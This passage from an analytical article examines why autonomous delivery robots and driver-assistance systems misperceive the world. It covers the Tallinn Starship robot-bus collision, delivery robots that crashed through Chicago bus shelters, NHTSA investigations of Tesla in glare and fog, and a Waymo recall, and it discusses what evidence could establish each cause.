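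TLT and Starship also disagree about what the robot did next. Novikov said that it "fled, if you can put it that way". Pepe Aaviksoo, Starship's head of operations, told ERR that the robot contacted an office team, whose job was to move it off the road, and then waited by the kerb. He said it was at the scene for about 10 minutes. Meanwhile, the bus had continued its route, as its driver and TLT's control centre had agreed. Both accounts could be true if the police learned of the collision only after the robot had gone.

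### Starship's explanation

When Aaviksoo spoke to ERR later that week, Starship's internal investigation was still open, but he already expected the improvements to be mainly in software. El Cronista's *Un robot de reparto cruzó en rojo, chocó y huyó* reports the fuller explanation he had given by 1 November. He said darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system, and the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's viewpoint, which made them harder to tell apart. He added that the robot's light sensitivity had not worked properly, and that the absence of approaching cars may have influenced its decision to cross.

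Camera height changes which signals overlap, so two signals can line up for a low robot but not for a person. As an invented example, suppose a pedestrian signal is 12 m away and 2.3 m above the ground, and a vehicle signal in the same direction is 20 m away and 3.5 m up. By the projection formula, a camera 0.5 m above the ground with a focal length of 1,000 pixels would show the first signal 1,000 × 1.8 / 12 = 150 pixels above the horizon and the second 1,000 × 3.0 / 20 = 150 pixels above it, so they would overlap. At a person's eye level of 1.6 m, the same camera would show them 58 and 95 pixels above the horizon.

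The conditions that Aaviksoo listed could each cause a different error, and Starship could use its recordings to test them separately.

| Condition | Possible error | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness and poor light sensitivity | The red light is too faint or too washed out for the software to recognise its colour | Measure the colour of the signal in the recorded images |
| Lit billboard behind the signals | The software mistakes part of the billboard for a signal, or misses the red light against it | Run the software again with the billboard darkened in the images |
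| Signals in line | The software detects a light correctly but assigns it to the wrong crossing or lane | Check which signal it assigned to the robot, then repeat with the signals farther apart |
| No cars approaching | The software is unsure about the signal and treats a clear road as evidence that it can cross | Repeat the decision with an approaching car added |

The third row describes a binding error, like those in the tests with coloured shapes. In the first row, the colour is already missing or wrong in the image, so better binding wouldn't help.

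Even if every part of the explanation is true, it is unclear why the robot failed on this occasion. Aaviksoo told the German news agency dpa that Starship's robots had crossed this junction successfully more than 4,000 times, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026). The signals stay in the same place, and the billboard was probably there on many earlier trips. Either something else was different that evening, or robots had misread the signal before without anyone noticing.

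The other is the bus. Estonian rules require a delivery robot to give way and make sure it is safe to cross, so a misread signal alone shouldn't have put it in front of a bus. The bus may have been out of view when the robot set off, or the robot may have failed to detect it, or detected it and misjudged its path. Aaviksoo's remark about approaching cars doesn't show which of these happened, and each would need a different fix.

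Starship's explanation for the misreading is plausible but not independently confirmed. Several outlets repeat it, but all trace it to Starship, which has an interest in how people understand the accident. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, classes the case as established by press reports and links to no regulator or court documents. Starship has promised to share its assessment with the public and the police, and has kept its robots away from the junction during its investigation.

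An official decision about fault might not explain the cause either. Lauri Potsepp of the Estonian Motor Insurance Bureau told ERR that the bus's insurer compensates injured passengers first. Who caused the accident is decided afterwards, based on what each driver should have done. An insurer could conclude that the robot should have stopped at the red light without finding out why it didn't.

### Broken bus shelters in Chicago

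Two delivery robots broke glass bus shelters in Chicago in late March 2026. One, which belonged to the food delivery company Serve Robotics, went through a shelter's glass wall and scattered glass over the pavement, according to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere*. Footage that spread online shows the robot shaking off pieces of glass afterwards.

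*Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, covers crashes in Chicago and Valence and reports no injuries. It attributes the crashes to failures in the robots' AI navigation systems. This is weak evidence of the cause, because an AI system wrote the summary and the entry elsewhere calls one of the collisions "alleged". The description is also too broad to identify the error, since a navigation failure could mean that a robot failed to detect the shelter's glass, misjudged its own position, or detected the glass but turned too late.

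An obvious possible explanation is that the robot didn't detect the glass, since depth models often estimate the distance to the surface behind a pane and laser light can pass through one. Footage of the aftermath can't show whether this or something else caused the collision, but the robot's record of obstacles just before the impact could. If the pane is missing from that record, the robot didn't detect it. If the pane is there at the right distance, the error came later, in planning or steering.

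Wilkins reports on a lawsuit against Starship in Arizona, in which a 73-year-old woman alleges that one of the company's robots knocked her down and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. Her account, even if a court accepts it, also doesn't establish whether the robot failed to detect a person on the ground or detected her and responded wrongly.

### Tesla cars in glare, fog and dust

A regulator's investigation can go further than press reports because the regulator can demand records from the manufacturer. In March 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened investigation EA26002 into Tesla's driver-assistance software, covering about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. EA stands for engineering analysis, a stage at which NHTSA examines a suspected defect more closely but has not concluded that it exists.

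The investigation concerns driving in glare, fog and dust, and whether the software notices when the cameras' view has become too poor. This differs from mistaking a reflection for a room, because much of the information never reaches the software. In uniform fog, the contrast between an object and its background falls with distance d as

C = C₀ · e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast without fog and β measures the fog's density. With β = 0.03 per metre, a pedestrian 50 m away keeps 22% of the original contrast and one 100 m away keeps 5%. Glare removes information in another way. If a camera's highest pixel value is 255, and both a pale coat and the bright road behind it reach that value, the coat has no visible edge.

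No software can reliably detect a pedestrian who has left almost no trace in the image, but it can detect that the whole view has lost contrast or that part of it is saturated, then slow the vehicle or warn the driver. If the software doesn't detect this degradation, it may treat an image with no visible obstacles as an empty road. EA26002 is relevant here mainly because of this failure to detect a degraded image. It has little bearing on whether a system can interpret a clear view of glass, mirrors or shadows.

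Shadows are a possible cause of the unexpected braking, often called phantom braking, in another NHTSA investigation of Tesla. The regulator opened it in February 2022 after 354 complaints about cars that slowed suddenly on highways. The complaints are good evidence of unexpected braking but not of its cause. A driver who reports that the car braked on a clear road just as it reached the shadow of a bridge can't tell whether the software reacted to the shadow, the bridge itself or a vehicle in another lane.

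### A Waymo car that lost sight of an officer

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, issued a recall in November 2026 over how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. The recall was prompted by an incident in which a police officer stopped a car, and the car drove off when it no longer detected the officer. A recall of driverless cars often means a change to their software.

A recall is usually better evidence of a cause than a news report, because US law requires the manufacturer to describe the defect to NHTSA and the manufacturer has the vehicle's records. But the description is the manufacturer's own account, and wording such as "failed to remain stopped" may not identify which part of the software was responsible.

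The car stopped, so it had responded to the right officer, which makes this error different from choosing the wrong person in a crowd. An instruction to stop remains valid when a van drives between the car and the officer, but a system that decides from the current image alone has no reason to stay stopped once the officer is out of view. The system needs to store the instruction as well as recognise the gesture.

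Besides memory, the car needs a rule for when the instruction ends. If it waits for the same officer to wave it on, it could block the road after the officer has left, but if it waits only five seconds, it could drive off while the officer is still behind the van. Benchmarks that use single photographs can't test this because the correct action depends on something no longer visible.

### Missing rates, controls and internal states

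Calculating an accident rate requires a count of accidents and a measure of exposure, such as deliveries made or distance travelled. According to dpa, Starship's robots have made 11 million deliveries and travelled 24 million km in seven countries. These totals can't be used with the accidents reported in Estonia to calculate a rate, because they cover a much larger area. The number of accidents is also uncertain. Maria Pashkevich, of Estonia's Transport Administration, told ERR after the Tallinn collision that its accident database contained no casualties from accidents with delivery robots, but that some incidents may not have been reported to the police.

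ERR found one earlier report, from April 2020, of a delivery robot colliding with a bus in Tallinn. The robot drove into the wheel of a turning bus, and nobody was hurt. Two reports in six years could mean that such collisions are rare, or that most never make the news.

The figure of 4,000 crossings is more useful because it concerns a single junction. One collision in about 4,000 crossings would be compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 700 and 1 in 160,000. Even that range probably overstates the risk at other junctions, since people looked up this junction's figure only after a collision there.

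It also measures collisions rather than misread signals. Suppose a robot enters the crossing on red once in 200 trips, and a vehicle is close enough to hit it one in 20 of those times. On average, 4,000 trips would produce 20 red-light crossings and one collision. If nobody checked the signal, Starship could count the other 19 as successful crossings. And if only 400 of the trips took place in the dark with the billboard lit, only those 400 are relevant to Starship's explanation.

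The Tesla figures have a similar gap. Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles doesn't give a crash rate for fog or glare, because most of those vehicles spend most of their time in clear conditions and drivers don't always use the software. A useful rate would be the number of crashes divided by the distance driven with the software on and the view obscured, compared with the rate for human drivers in the same conditions.

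Case reports also lack controls. The Tallinn collision combined darkness, a billboard, aligned signals and a road that may have looked clear. Nobody can tell from one event whether it would have happened with the billboard switched off. Starship could find out by testing robots on a closed copy of the crossing and changing one condition at a time. Fixing everything at once may prevent another collision but wouldn't identify the cause.

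Finally, outsiders can't examine what the software represented internally when it made its decision. Zou and Marttinen needed access to a model's internal features to discover that it had encoded the correct depth but used another cue to answer. Similarly, the robot's software in Tallinn may have registered the red pedestrian signal but followed a different light. Footage from a bus camera can't show whether this happened, and even the robot's own images wouldn't be enough without the version of the software that processed them.
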